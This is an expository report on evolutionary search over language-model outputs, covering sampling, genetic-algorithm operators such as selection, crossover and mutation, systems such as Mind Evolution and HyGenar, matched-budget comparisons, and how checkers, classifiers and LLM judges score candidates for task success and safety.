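# Evolutionary search over language-model outputs, with fitness scores for safety and task success

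## Background: repeated sampling and genetic algorithms

Evolutionary search over language-model outputs gets better answers from a model without training it further. A program asks the model for several answers to one problem, scores them, and has the model write new answers by altering or combining the ones that scored well. After some rounds, the program returns the best answer it has found. The score can measure task success, compliance with safety rules, or both. The method combines two older ideas, repeated sampling and the genetic algorithm. Repeated sampling relies on a language model giving different outputs to the same prompt. The genetic algorithm is a search procedure that computer scientists modelled on natural selection in the 1960s.

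### Why one prompt gives many outputs

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one token and adds it to the text. The model then uses the extended text to compute the next set of probabilities. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes this loop as running until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. Each draw changes the input to every later step, so one different word near the beginning can lead to a quite different answer.

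A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. If the model's raw score for token $i$ is $z_i$, the sampler divides all scores by the temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of $T=1$, the split becomes about 94 to 6 at $T=0.5$ and about 67 to 33 at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches 0, the top token gets nearly all the probability, which practitioners call greedy decoding. High temperatures make it more likely that an improbable token will spoil the text. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes that this occasionally happens even at $T=1$, which is why many samplers exclude the least likely tokens.

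Outputs can vary even at temperature 0. Horace He gave one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, as he reports in Thinking Machines' 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". He traces the split to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so rounding makes the sums differ slightly. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates this accidental randomness from the deliberate randomness of sampling. Evolutionary search relies on deliberate randomness, while the accidental kind mostly makes runs harder to reproduce.

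### Plain sampling, best-of-N and revision

Plain sampling draws each output from the model with the same prompt, without using earlier outputs. Best-of-N draws N outputs this way, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) write the outputs for problem $x$ as $y^{(1)},\ldots,y^{(N)}$, drawn independently from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, the distribution of the model with parameters $\theta$. Best-of-N returns the output with the largest verifier score $V(x,y)$.

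If a single draw is correct with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ independent draws is correct with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. When $p$ is 1%, this probability is 63% after 100 draws and 92% after 250. When $p$ is 0.01%, it is only about 1% after 100 draws.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how "coverage", the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, grows with the number of samples. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, coverage for the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt per bug to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time, built on stronger models, solved 43%. Coverage $c$ often followed $c \approx \exp(ak^b)$, where $k$ is the number of samples and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data, though the fit was poor for some models. Drawing more samples helps little when a model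 almost never writes a correct answer. For example, the Pythia family of small models solved no problems in a competitive-programming set even with 10,000 attempts at each.

Repeated sampling also needs a way to identify correct samples. Unit tests can do this for code, and proof checkers can do it for formal proofs. For ordinary mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues tried majority voting and reward models, which are trained to rate answers. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on the MATH benchmark, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The largest gain in accuracy from any method of choosing the final answer was from 40.50% to 41.41%, so that method still chose a wrong answer for more than half the problems. An evolutionary search depends even more on its scorer, because the scores determine which candidates become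 parents as well as which one is returned at the end.

In revision, the model writes an answer, receives criticism or an error report, writes a new version, and repeats the process. Because each version builds on the one before, revision can fix a nearly correct plan that plain sampling would have discarded, but it can also get stuck. Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, ran their revision baseline as 10 separate threads of 80 turns each because they rarely saw any improvement after 80 turns in a single thread.

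A genetic algorithm is meant to combine the wide exploration of plain sampling with revision's use of earlier failures. Plain sampling doesn't use failed outputs to improve later ones, and revision follows only one line of attempts at a time.

### The genetic algorithm

John Holland and his students at the University of Michigan developed the genetic algorithm in the 1960s and 1970s. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, illustrates it with a robot that has to get from an entrance to an exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits encode each move (00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward, 11 for right), so a string of 200 bits encodes a complete route. Each string is a candidate, and the candidates held at one time are the population.

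The algorithm starts with random strings. It lets the robot follow each route and measures how many steps from the exit the robot ends up: the shorter the distance, the higher the fitness score. The next population then comes from three operations:

- Selection draws pairs of parents, with better odds for fitter strings. The same string can be a parent several times, and a weak string still has a chance.
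- Crossover cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps the tails. Mitchell's example cuts 10000100 and 11111111 after the third bit, which gives 10011111 and 11100100.
- Mutation flips each bit of the children with a small probability, such as one in a thousand.

When there are as many children as parents, the children replace the old population, completing one generation. A typical run has 50 to 500 or more generations.

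Crossover can help when one route begins well and another ends well, because a child can inherit both halves. The child may still fail, since the second parent's ending worked from the position where that parent's opening left the robot, and the same moves may run into a wall from a different position. Holland (2010), in *Genetic Algorithms*, an article for general readers that is older than its online copy, calls the useful fragments "building blocks" and works out how easily crossover breaks them. In a string of six symbols, only one of the five possible cuts separates two given neighbours, but all five separate the first symbol from the last. According to Holland, mutation keeps the population from becoming uniform but does not generally advance the search on its own.

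Cutting a bit string or flipping its bits always yields another valid string, but text lacks this property. Holland observed that mating or mutating the text of a program in FORTRAN, an early programming language, would in most cases produce "no program at all". He therefore invented a code in which every string of symbols meant something. For decades, anyone who wanted to evolve a new kind of object first had to find a suitable encoding.

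A language model avoids much of this problem because it can read two travel plans and write a third that is still a travel plan. *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) defines a variation operator as one that takes a set of parents and returns a child drawn at random from a distribution that depends on them. The operator is called mutation when there is one parent and crossover when there are more. This definition doesn't require cutting strings, so prompting a model with the parents and taking its continuation as the child also qualifies.

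### What evolves, and what stays fixed

In the searches this report covers, a candidate is one complete output, which can be an answer, a plan, a program, or the next action of an agent (a language model that acts through software tools). The search doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or the instructions that tell the model how to improve a candidate. When the search stops, the user has a better answer to one problem, but a search on the next problem starts from scratch.

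Researchers have applied the same algorithm to other objects, and the results are easy to mix up. Promptbreeder (2023) evolves prompts to find an instruction that works across many problems. EvoAgent evolves a team of agents that then works on the task. Lee and colleagues cite its best result on TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, as 7.2% with GPT-4, against more than 95% for their own search over plans with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two results rely on different models and different feedback, so the gap doesn't show how well evolving agents works in general. Researchers were evolving neural network weights before any of these systems existed, and Mitchell listed this among the applications of genetic algorithms in 1995.

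A program counts as an output if the user asked for it, but as part of the agent if it wraps around the model and controls how the model works on every task. Xu and colleagues present a borderline case because they use evolved outputs as training data. The search does not change the model's weights, but the subsequent training does, so an improvement in the retrained model is not evidence about search at the time of answering.

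### From bit strings to agents

Researchers began trying to evolve solutions by computer in the late 1950s. According to Holland, these attempts fared poorly because they relied on mutation and neglected mating. His 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, set out the theory of genetic algorithms. Researchers later trained small neural networks to help the search by encoding or proposing candidates, often using data from the search in progress. Meyerson and colleagues list papers that did this from 2014 onwards.

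Large language models made that training unnecessary. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) used a language model to mutate candidates. In 2023, Meyerson and colleagues prompted a language model to perform crossover, which they tried on bit strings, sentences, equations, image prompts and Python code. Much of the other work in 2023 searched over programs or prompts. FunSearch, the best-known example, searched for programs that yield mathematical discoveries. Programs suit this kind of search because a computer can run and score them. AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve continued this line of work in 2025.

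Also in 2025, Lee and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the method to answers in ordinary language. Their system, Mind Evolution, evolves travel plans and meeting schedules, and a program parses each plan and checks it against the constraints. They did not need to translate the problem into formal logic, but somebody still had to write the checking program. In 2026, Xu and colleagues recombined unfinished lines of reasoning as well as complete answers. The same year, an experiment called LLM-based Constraint Optimization applied evolutionary search to the actions of agents, with safety as part of the score.

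### Matched budgets

An evolutionary search calls the model many times, so comparing it with a single answer proves very little. A fair comparison uses a matched budget, meaning that each method gets the same amount of some resource. Several resources could be matched, and which method does better can depend on the one chosen.

Brown and colleagues show that repeated sampling can let a weaker model solve more problems than stronger ones for less money. With one attempt per bug on SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of bugs, GPT-4o 24.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.7%. With five attempts per bug, DeepSeek's model solved 29.6%. Those five attempts cost $10.80 for the whole benchmark, compared with $39 for one attempt per bug by GPT-4o and $51 by Claude. DeepSeek's advantage depends on having the repository's own tests to identify the attempt that worked.

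The same thing can happen between search methods. Lee and colleagues capped best-of-N and Mind Evolution at 800 candidates per problem and gave revision a similar allowance, then recorded what each method actually used. These are their averages per problem, at prices of October 2024:

| Task | Method | Model calls | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | Best-of-N | 472 | 4.44M | $0.47 |
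| | Revision | 280 | 35.53M | $2.75 |
| | Mind Evolution | 174 | 3.10M | $0.29 |
| Trip Planning | Best-of-N | 274 | 0.61M | $0.10 |
| | Revision | 391 | 41.57M | $3.23 |
| | Mind Evolution | 168 | 1.48M | $0.17 |
| Meeting Planning | Best-of-N | 444 | 3.99M | $0.39 |
| | Revision | 484 | 32.16M | $2.53 |
| | Mind Evolution | 406 | 5.35M | $0.52 |

On TravelPlanner, Mind Evolution's evolutionary search used fewer resources than best-of-N by every measure. On Trip Planning and Meeting Planning, it made fewer calls but cost more, because its prompts are longer. A request to improve earlier plans has to include those plans and the comments on them. Per call, Mind Evolution cost about 1.5 times as much as best-of-N on Meeting Planning and nearly three times as much on Trip Planning. A limit on calls or candidates therefore favors evolutionary search more than a limit on dollars would. Revision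 was the most expensive method. On TravelPlanner, it cost almost six times as much as best-of-N despite making far fewer calls.

Repeated sampling can also take less time, because all the samples can run at once, whereas each generation of a genetic algorithm has to wait for the previous generation's scores. When scoring uses most of the resources, for example because each candidate action needs a full simulated run of an agent, comparisons should probably give both methods the same number of evaluations.

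Lee and colleagues suspect that best-of-N did badly on TravelPlanner because the task has unstated rules, such as that a trip must end in the city where it began. Their checking program reports violations of these rules in words. Mind Evolution puts those reports into its prompts, while best-of-N uses only the score. So even at equal spending, some of Mind Evolution's advantage may come from being told the rules, which a longer prompt could also have provided for plain sampling. The comparison to look for in each study is therefore whether the search beats plain sampling with the same scorer and budget.

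## How new candidates are made and selected

Best-of-N and evolutionary search both start by sampling a set of outputs and scoring them. Best-of-N uses its whole budget on that set. Evolutionary search keeps part of the budget to generate children from the candidates that scored well, so it outperforms best-of-N only if a child is more likely to be good than another fresh sample. That depends on how the search picks parents and how the model uses them to generate children.

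### One full cycle

Most of the systems in this report follow some version of this outline:

```
population = N outputs sampled from one or more models
score every candidate in population
best = highest-scoring candidate

repeat for at most G generations:
    if best meets the target: stop
    children = empty list
    repeat N times:
        parents = select(population, scores)
        child = crossover(parents)
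        with probability m: child = mutate(child)
        child = parse_and_repair(child, at most K retries)
        if child is valid and new: add it to children
    score every child
    best = highest-scoring of best and children
    population = replace(population, children)

return best
```

Suppose a user wants a four-day trip on a fixed budget. The program prompts the model for ten itineraries and scores each one. It then randomly picks two, favoring those with higher scores, and has the model combine them into a new itinerary. Sometimes it also prompts the model for a small change to the result, such as a different museum. It checks that the new itinerary has the right format and still covers four days. If not, it sends the text back to the model with an error message. After ten such attempts, it scores the new itineraries, chooses which old and new ones to keep, and repeats the process.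 It stops when an itinerary meets every requirement or when it reaches the limit on generations.

The outlined search produces up to N × (G + 1) candidates, where N is the population size and G is the number of generations. With G = 0, it reduces to best-of-N. A population of ten run for five generations produces up to 60 candidates, so for a fair comparison it should be compared with best-of-60, even though the search never holds more than a few candidates at a time. LLM-based Constraint Optimization, the safety experiment on agents, runs only one round of this cycle.

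### The initial population

The program samples its first candidates from a language model, usually by sending the same prompt N times in parallel. A classical genetic algorithm starts from random strings, but random text would be gibberish. In *A Hybrid Genetic Algorithm–Large Language Model Framework for Structured Task Optimization*, Shum, Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest rewording the prompt between calls or raising the temperature to get more varied candidates. In *MultiGA*, Ng, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2025) sample from several models instead.

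The later steps of the search need usable candidates to work on. *HyGenar* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) evolves formal grammars, sets of rules that define which strings belong to a language. Each problem gives three strings the grammar must accept and three it must reject. The small model Mistral 7B wrote a grammar with valid syntax for only 1% of the problems, and it solved just 1% of them even after the evolutionary search. Sending the parser's error messages back to the model raised its success rate from 0% to 8%. Most of the other seven models wrote valid grammars far more often, and the search helped all of them.

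A model often repeats an answer in slightly different words, and independent sampling does nothing to prevent these near-duplicates. Each one uses a model call and a round of scoring but gives the program almost no new information. Two near-duplicates are also useless as a pair of parents, because neither has anything the other lacks. A program can easily delete exact duplicates, but that won't catch two itineraries that describe the same hotel and sights in different sentences.

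### Scoring and selecting parents

Next, the program gives every candidate a fitness score. In HyGenar, a grammar earns one point for each of the six example strings it handles correctly, and a grammar with invalid syntax scores −1. Most systems then use the fitness scores to choose parents through some form of top-k, tournament or softmax selection.

Top-k selection ranks the candidates and lets only the best k become parents. HyGenar keeps the better half of its population and draws pairs from that half at random. *AutoICE* (2025), a system that evolves C code meant for automatic verification, pairs only candidates with the highest fitness, so that fewer syntax errors pass to the next generation. Top-k is simple and spends no model calls on low-scoring parents, but a candidate that scores just below the cutoff cannot become a parent.

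Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random and makes the best of them a parent. Larger tournaments favor top candidates more strongly. Like top-k, this rule uses only the order of the scores, so the size of a candidate's lead doesn't affect its odds of being selected.

Softmax selection, also known as Boltzmann selection, uses the sizes of the gaps. It applies the formula that samplers use for tokens to whole candidates. If candidate $i$ has score $s_i$, the program chooses it as a parent with probability

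$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ here is a setting of the search program, separate from the model's sampling temperature.

Take five candidates with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and a selection temperature of 0.2. Dividing the scores by 0.2 gives 4.5, 3.5, 3, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 90.0, 33.1, 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 153.3. Dividing each by that sum gives selection probabilities of about 0.59, 0.22, 0.13, 0.05 and 0.02. Here is how the same five candidates fare under other rules, assuming that a tournament never draws the same candidate twice:

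| Rule | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2, then a random pick | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tournament of two | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Tournament of three | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, T = 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Softmax, T = 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

At a temperature of 1, the best candidate is only twice as likely to become a parent as the worst, so the scores have little effect on the search. At 0.05, nearly every child comes from the current best candidate, so the search becomes repeated revision of one answer. The useful range lies in between and depends on how reliable the scores are. If a judge's scores are noisy, a candidate that scored 0.7 may actually be better than a higher-scoring one. A weak candidate may also contain a good part that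 the others lack, such as the only affordable hotel.

Softmax selection depends only on the differences between scores, so it is easy to use with penalties. Lee and colleagues subtract points for every broken constraint, so a perfect travel plan scores zero and all others score below it. However, the temperature has to suit the scale of the scores. If the five candidates above had scored 90, 70, 60, 40 and 20 points, a temperature of 0.2 would make the leader a parent practically every time. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026), in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, avoid this by applying the formula to ranks. Each step down the ranking multiplies a candidate's chance of selection by about 0.61.

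Near-duplicates do more harm when the program chooses parents. Suppose the population contains two extra copies of the candidate that scored 0.9. At a temperature of 0.2, the chance of drawing that text as a parent rises from 59% to 81%, although its score hasn't changed. If the program draws two parents independently, about two-thirds of the pairs now contain the same text twice.

### Splicing formal parts

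Where a candidate has formal parts, a program can perform crossover without calling a model. HyGenar picks a random position in the list of grammar rules, takes the rules before that position from one parent, and takes the rest from the other. For example, these two grammars each define a two-word language:

```
Parent A                        Parent B
<s>    ::= <noun> " " <verb>    <s>      ::= <animal> <verb>
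<noun> ::= "dog"                <animal> ::= "cat"
<verb> ::= "runs"               <verb>   ::= "sleeps"
```

A cut before the third rule gives a child with two rules from A and one from B. The child accepts the string "dog sleeps", combining A's word spacing with B's verb. A cut before the second rule gives a child with only the first rule from A. That rule refers to `<noun>`, which neither of B's remaining rules defines, so the child is invalid and scores −1. As with Holland's FORTRAN programs, the operator cuts the text regardless of what the pieces mean.

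HyGenar performs this crossover with probability 0.7 and mutation with probability 0.3. Half of the mutations are local edits, which shuffle the symbols within a rule or insert spaces. Shuffling can turn a rule for expressions like "a * b" into one for expressions like "* a b". Tang and colleagues added the space edit because some models kept leaving out spaces even when instructed not to. In the other half of the mutations, a language model is given the grammar and the six examples and prompted to write a new grammar. The model can add or remove rules and restructure the whole grammar, which the local edits cannot do.

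Splicing requires few model calls. With a population of ten and five generations, HyGenar makes about 50 children, but only seven or eight of them should need a model call. GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate was 37% with one direct answer, 38% with up to five turns of revision using parser feedback, and 61% with HyGenar's search. However, Tang and colleagues did not compare the search with best-of-N using the same scorer. The initial population alone includes ten attempts at each problem, so the experiment doesn't show how much splicing contributed.

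### Prompting a model for a child

Language Model Crossover, introduced by Meyerson and colleagues, needs almost no prompt. The program picks a few parents at random and writes them on separate lines. The model continues the text, and the program treats each new line as a possible child. This works because a model trained to predict text tends to continue patterns. For example, after several equations that fit a dataset, the next line is likely to be a similar equation. With no parents in the prompt, the procedure is plain sampling.

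Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on six-bit strings with a small Pythia model. The share of valid children approached 100% as the number of parents in the prompt rose. The number of new strings peaked at four parents, and with five the model more often copied a parent exactly. Children also resembled their parents. When all the parents were within one bit of 111111, the children were clearly closer to that string than to 000000, and the reverse held for parents near 000000.

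A language model that produces offspring resembling their parents can still do worse than an ordinary operator. In a further test, a population of ten bit strings evolved towards a string of ten 1s. Language Model Crossover succeeded in 16 of 20 runs, while the classical method of cutting, swapping and flipping bits succeeded in all 20. The language models were small, and classical operators work best on bit strings.

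Most later systems tell the model what to do with the parents. In GA-LLM, the framework of Shum and colleagues, the crossover prompt shows two itineraries and asks for a new one that combines elements of both within the budget. The mutation prompt shows one itinerary and asks the model to change an activity or adjust the schedule. In their crossover example, one parent has excellent sights but is slightly over budget, and the other is affordable but misses popular attractions. The child can take the sights from the first and the cheaper hotel from the second, and the model adjusts the rest of the text so that the days still fit together. Simply splicing the two texts would be unlikely to produce such a coherent plan. Shum and colleagues give worked examples showing that the procedure runs, such as a four-day plan for Shanghai that costs 4,890 yuan against a limit of 5,000. They don't show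 that crossover helps, because they don't compare the results with an equal number of plain samples.

The wording of the prompt can change what an operator does. *RAISE* (2026), which evolves heuristics (rules of thumb written as Python functions), has two operators that use several parents. One prompts the model to write a heuristic with a totally different form from all of them. The other prompts it to identify the idea the parents share and build a new variant on it. Both count as crossover under Meyerson and colleagues' definition because they use more than one parent, but the first uses the parents as examples to avoid. *RAISE* also splits mutation into free changes to the logic and changes to the numerical settings alone. AutoICE takes a more conservative approach to crossover, prompting the model to use one parent as the baseline and improve it with insights and logic from the other.

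### Checking and repairing a child

A language model can produce an invalid child from two valid parents, so most systems check its output before scoring it. GA-LLM converts every output into a structured record with fields for the days, activities and total cost. If the conversion fails, the program rejects the candidate or tries to repair it, for example by prompting the model to fix the format. It also checks hard limits such as the budget, and either removes a plan that breaks them or gives it a very low score.

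*From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* (Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum, 2026) sets out an order for checking new candidates. The program first looks for the agreed format, then parses the content, and only then tests whether the candidate obeys the rules of the problem, which usually takes the most computation. It stops at the first failure and sends the model a specific error message.

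They illustrate this with a constructed example, not an experimental result, in which a salesman must visit five cities and return home by a short route. The current route visits the cities in the order 0, 2, 3, 4, 1 and has a length of 9.236. The model proposes 0, 1, 4, 4, 2, which has the right format but visits city 4 twice and leaves out city 3. The program returns the list and identifies these errors, and the model then proposes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which has a length of 8.000. Because of the repair, this step of the search used two model calls.

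With a limit of K retries, each step can use up to K + 1 calls. Comparing two methods at the same number of steps or finished candidates can therefore give the one with repair many more calls. Repair also gives the search feedback, such as a message that a route leaves out city 3, which plain sampling doesn't normally receive. If repair accounts for most of a search's advantage, then best-of-N with the same repair step should do about as well. Chacón Sartori and colleagues suggest also using the retry count to check the prompt, since frequent failures mean that it isn't steering the model towards valid candidates.

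### What a child may fail to inherit

A model asked to combine two parents may produce a child with the strengths of neither. It may drop a detail that made one parent score well, or write the kind of answer it would have written anyway. Chong and colleagues measured this while evolving agents' system prompts rather than single outputs, but the request to the model is similar.

The agents negotiate over a patent, a territory and a staffing decision. A prompt of one or two sentences gives each agent its style, such as hard-liner or conceder. For each merge, the model received the first parent's prompt, three replies from the second parent (the "donor"), and a request to adopt a stated share of the donor's behavior. The researchers then ran both parents and the child through eight scripted situations many times and recorded what each agent claimed or accepted. They used these records to place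 the child on a scale from 0 (acts like the first parent) to 1 (acts like the donor).

One operator had the model rewrite the first parent's whole prompt. When the requested share from the donor was zero, the median child was already 0.30 of the way from the first parent to the donor. For children that the model wrote without seeing the donor, the figure was 0.39. Paraphrasing the prompt had changed the agent's behavior, and the change happened to be towards the donor. Raising the requested share to 30% moved the child only 0.10 further, a third of the amount requested. A researcher who compared the child only with its parents would have measured about 0.40 and concluded that it had inherited a great deal from the donor.

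Operators that preserved the first parent's text did better. When the model had to keep every unreplaced passage word for word, a request for 30% moved the child by 0.40. When the program left the prompt intact and added short rules the model had drawn from the donor's replies, the child moved by 0.33. But it moved just as far when the requested share was 15%, so the share didn't really control how far the child moved.

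Chong and colleagues then ran the full cycle for 40 generations with 12 agents, replacing two per generation. With free rewriting, the agents' average score against a fixed panel of opponents rose from 0.66 to 0.738, but in all three runs it stayed below 0.771, the score of the best of the 12 starting prompts. With added rules, the average rose from 0.65 to 0.850 and passed the best starting prompt's score in all three runs.

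Average fitness can rise even when no new candidate is better than the old ones. The five candidates from the selection example have a mean score of 0.56, and deleting the worst raises the mean to 0.65 without adding any new candidate. A rise in average fitness over the generations is therefore poor evidence that crossover works. Good evidence would, at the very least, show that the best final candidate scores higher than the best initial one.

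The experiment used one model, one game and 16 pairs of parents, so its figures may not apply to travel plans or programs. Meyerson and colleagues did find inheritance in their bit-string test, but that task was far simpler. A search can also succeed when children inherit little from their parents, because the scorer gives any good candidate a high score, whatever its origin. In that case, the model is mostly supplying fresh variants, and choosing parents carefully contributes less than the genetic vocabulary suggests.

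### Replacement and stopping

After scoring the children, the program selects which candidates to keep. HyGenar replaces the whole population in every generation. This keeps bringing in new candidates but can lose a good one, so GA-LLM carries over a few top scorers (the "elite") unchanged. The outline above avoids the same loss by storing the best candidate separately.

In the basic algorithm of Meyerson and colleagues, the children join the old population, and the program cuts the combined group back to its former size by fitness. Because the algorithm draws parents at random, only this cut favours better candidates. Chong and colleagues remove two agents per generation. The worst-ranked agents are the most likely to be removed, but new children are exempt until they have a score.

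Keeping old candidates lets copies build up. By generation 40, five to ten of the 12 agents in each run with added text were copies of another agent, compared with one to three under free rewriting. The runs with added text still reached higher scores, so having many copies doesn't prove that a search has failed, though it leaves the program with few distinct parents.

A search can stop when it finds a candidate that meets the target, when it runs out of generations, or when the best score hasn't improved for some time. The first option requires a scorer that can check whether a candidate meets the target. A TravelPlanner plan is valid if it satisfies all the constraints, so Lee and colleagues could stop at the first valid plan. In Meeting Planning, the goal is to schedule as many meetings as possible, and the program cannot check whether another meeting would have fitted, so each search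 ran to its limit. This is partly why Mind Evolution made more than twice as many model calls on Meeting Planning as on TravelPlanner.

### Mind Evolution's procedure

Lee and colleagues use these steps in Mind Evolution, but they merge crossover and mutation into one step and divide the population into four groups, which they call islands.

In the merged step, the same model plays two roles in a conversation. The program gives the "critic" the parent plans and the checker's comments on them. The critic analyses the plans, interprets the comments and suggests corrections. The "author" then writes one improved plan. The same prompt is used whether the program supplies several parents, which the author can merge, or only one to revise. Lee and colleagues separated the roles hoping the model would criticise plans more thoroughly before rewriting them.

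One generation on one island goes as follows:

1. The program starts five conversations. For each, it draws up to five parents by softmax selection. With a probability of one in six it draws none, and the model writes a plan from scratch.
2. The critic and the author produce a first child from the parents.
3. The checker scores that child, and the critic and the author revise it. They do this three times, so the conversation yields four candidates.
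4. The program adds the 20 new candidates to the island and deletes duplicates. It doesn't remove weak candidates, which simply have a low chance of becoming parents.
5. The program copies the island's five best candidates to the next island. The fourth island passes its candidates to the first.

If the model fails to produce a readable plan, the program tries up to five times before giving up on that turn.

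Lee and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Flash for ten generations on four islands, with five conversations of four turns each, which allows at most 10 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 800 candidates. For problems that Flash left unsolved, they ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with eight conversations of three turns, which allows up to 960 more.

The same figures give at most 10 × 4 × 5 = 200 conversations, and only the first candidate in each can come directly from selected parents. The other candidates, up to 600, are each a revision of the one before. Mind Evolution therefore combines selection with short runs of revision, which produce up to three-quarters of the candidates, and selection determines where those runs start. A win over best-of-N could come from either selection or revision.

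The islands preserve variety. In a single population, the descendants of one early leader can crowd out other approaches before they have had time to mature. Separate islands can develop different plans, and the migration of five candidates per generation spreads good ones slowly. Every three generations, the program also resets the two islands with the lowest average scores, replacing their populations with strong candidates from all the islands. It can take the five highest scorers, but these may be near-duplicates. Lee and colleagues prefer to show the model the top 15 and have it choose five good plans that differ substantially from each other. On TravelPlanner, this method raised the success rate from 91.1% to 95.6%, or eight more of the 180 problems.

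Lee and colleagues also tested the effect of the islands on ten-city trips, the hardest in their Trip Planning set. The search solved 87.5% of the problems with four islands, and 77.4% with one island and 20 conversations per generation. Both versions could produce 800 candidates with the same model, prompts and checker, so neither a larger sample nor better feedback explains the gap. They then varied the number of generations while keeping the total number of candidates roughly the same. Five generations with ten conversations per island solved 82.5%, ten generations with five solved 87.5%, and thirteen generations with four solved 85.0%. If the 320 validation problems divide evenly among trips of three to ten cities, each percentage is based on about 40 problems, so the islands' advantage would be about four problems and the difference between five and ten generations would be two.

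## How candidates are scored for task success and safety

Selection requires a score for every candidate. A program can score a travel plan by adding up prices and comparing dates. It is much harder to write a program that detects insulting tweets or reckless agent actions, so searches that score safety often rely on language models or other trained models, which make mistakes.

### Checkers

A checker tests a candidate against explicit rules. It usually runs in a fraction of a second, makes no model calls and gives the same candidate the same score every time. Most of the effort goes into writing the rules, which is often easier than solving the problem. In StegPoet, a task that Lee and colleagues devised, the model has to hide a sequence of numbers in a poem or story by giving each number a code word. A short program can find the code words and check their order, even though it couldn't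 write the poem.

Checkers mostly err by missing faults. Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk in *trajectory-judge* and scored 100 correct agent runs and 300 runs with one inserted fault each. His eight-rule checker raised no false alarms and caught every fault of four types, such as a refund without an eligibility check. But it missed all 50 runs in which the agent fetched the order twice and never read the refund policy, and all 50 in which the reply contained an invented promise. Mohammadi then wrote a rule that required a fixed sequence of steps. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent skipped the policy, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed. A search using the stricter checker could penalize agents for harmless departures from the required sequence.

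A checker may also measure a stand-in for quality. *MOAE* (Multi-Objective Agent Evolution; Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) scores how well an agent went about planning a trip, partly with rules that the agent can satisfy while writing a poor plan. Information coverage makes up 30% of the score, and the agent gets credit for calling the restaurant search tool even if it ignores the results. Support from evidence makes up another 25%, and a restaurant's name can count as supported if 60% of its longer words appear somewhere in the search results.

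### Classifiers and reward models

A trained classifier estimates how likely a text is to belong to some category, such as toxic language. *LCO*, a paper on LLM-based Constraint Optimization (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses Google's Perspective API to score the toxicity of tweets. Scoring takes one call per candidate, usually to a model much smaller than the one writing the text. A classifier is of little use outside its category, so a polite tweet with dangerous medical advice can get a very low toxicity score.

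Classifiers and judges can also disagree about which requests are safe. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave 56 requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects to the safety classifier LlamaGuard and to six language models acting as judges. LlamaGuard rated 29% of the requests safe, while no judge rated more than about 7% safe. The labels may explain part of the gap, because the judges could also answer "dual-use", while LlamaGuard had to choose between safe and unsafe.

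A reward model rates the quality of an answer with a single number. Developers typically train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, so it predicts approval, and a convincing wrong answer can score well. The mathematics experiment by Brown and colleagues showed that a reward model can also fail to pick out a correct answer when the samples contain one.

### Judges

A judge can assess whatever its prompt describes, including cases that nobody wrote a rule for. This takes at least one model call per candidate, and for an agent the judge may have to read a whole run. Comparing candidates in pairs takes more calls, since ten candidates form 45 pairs. The order of presentation can also affect the judge's choice. In one training run described in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), the judge preferred whichever agent run came first about 60% of the time.

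Judges often agree with people on 80% to 90% of cases. In *ParaAgent* (2026), a judge of task answers matched human labels 89% of the time for quality, 83% for faithfulness and 81% for utility. *DailySafe* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual labels on 89.7% of 300 interactions for safety, 88.0% for helpfulness and 87.0% for both. These figures imply that it got both verdicts wrong on 28 interactions and only one wrong on 11. Because its safety and helpfulness errors mostly fell on the same interactions, a good helpfulness score gave little reason to trust a doubtful safety score.

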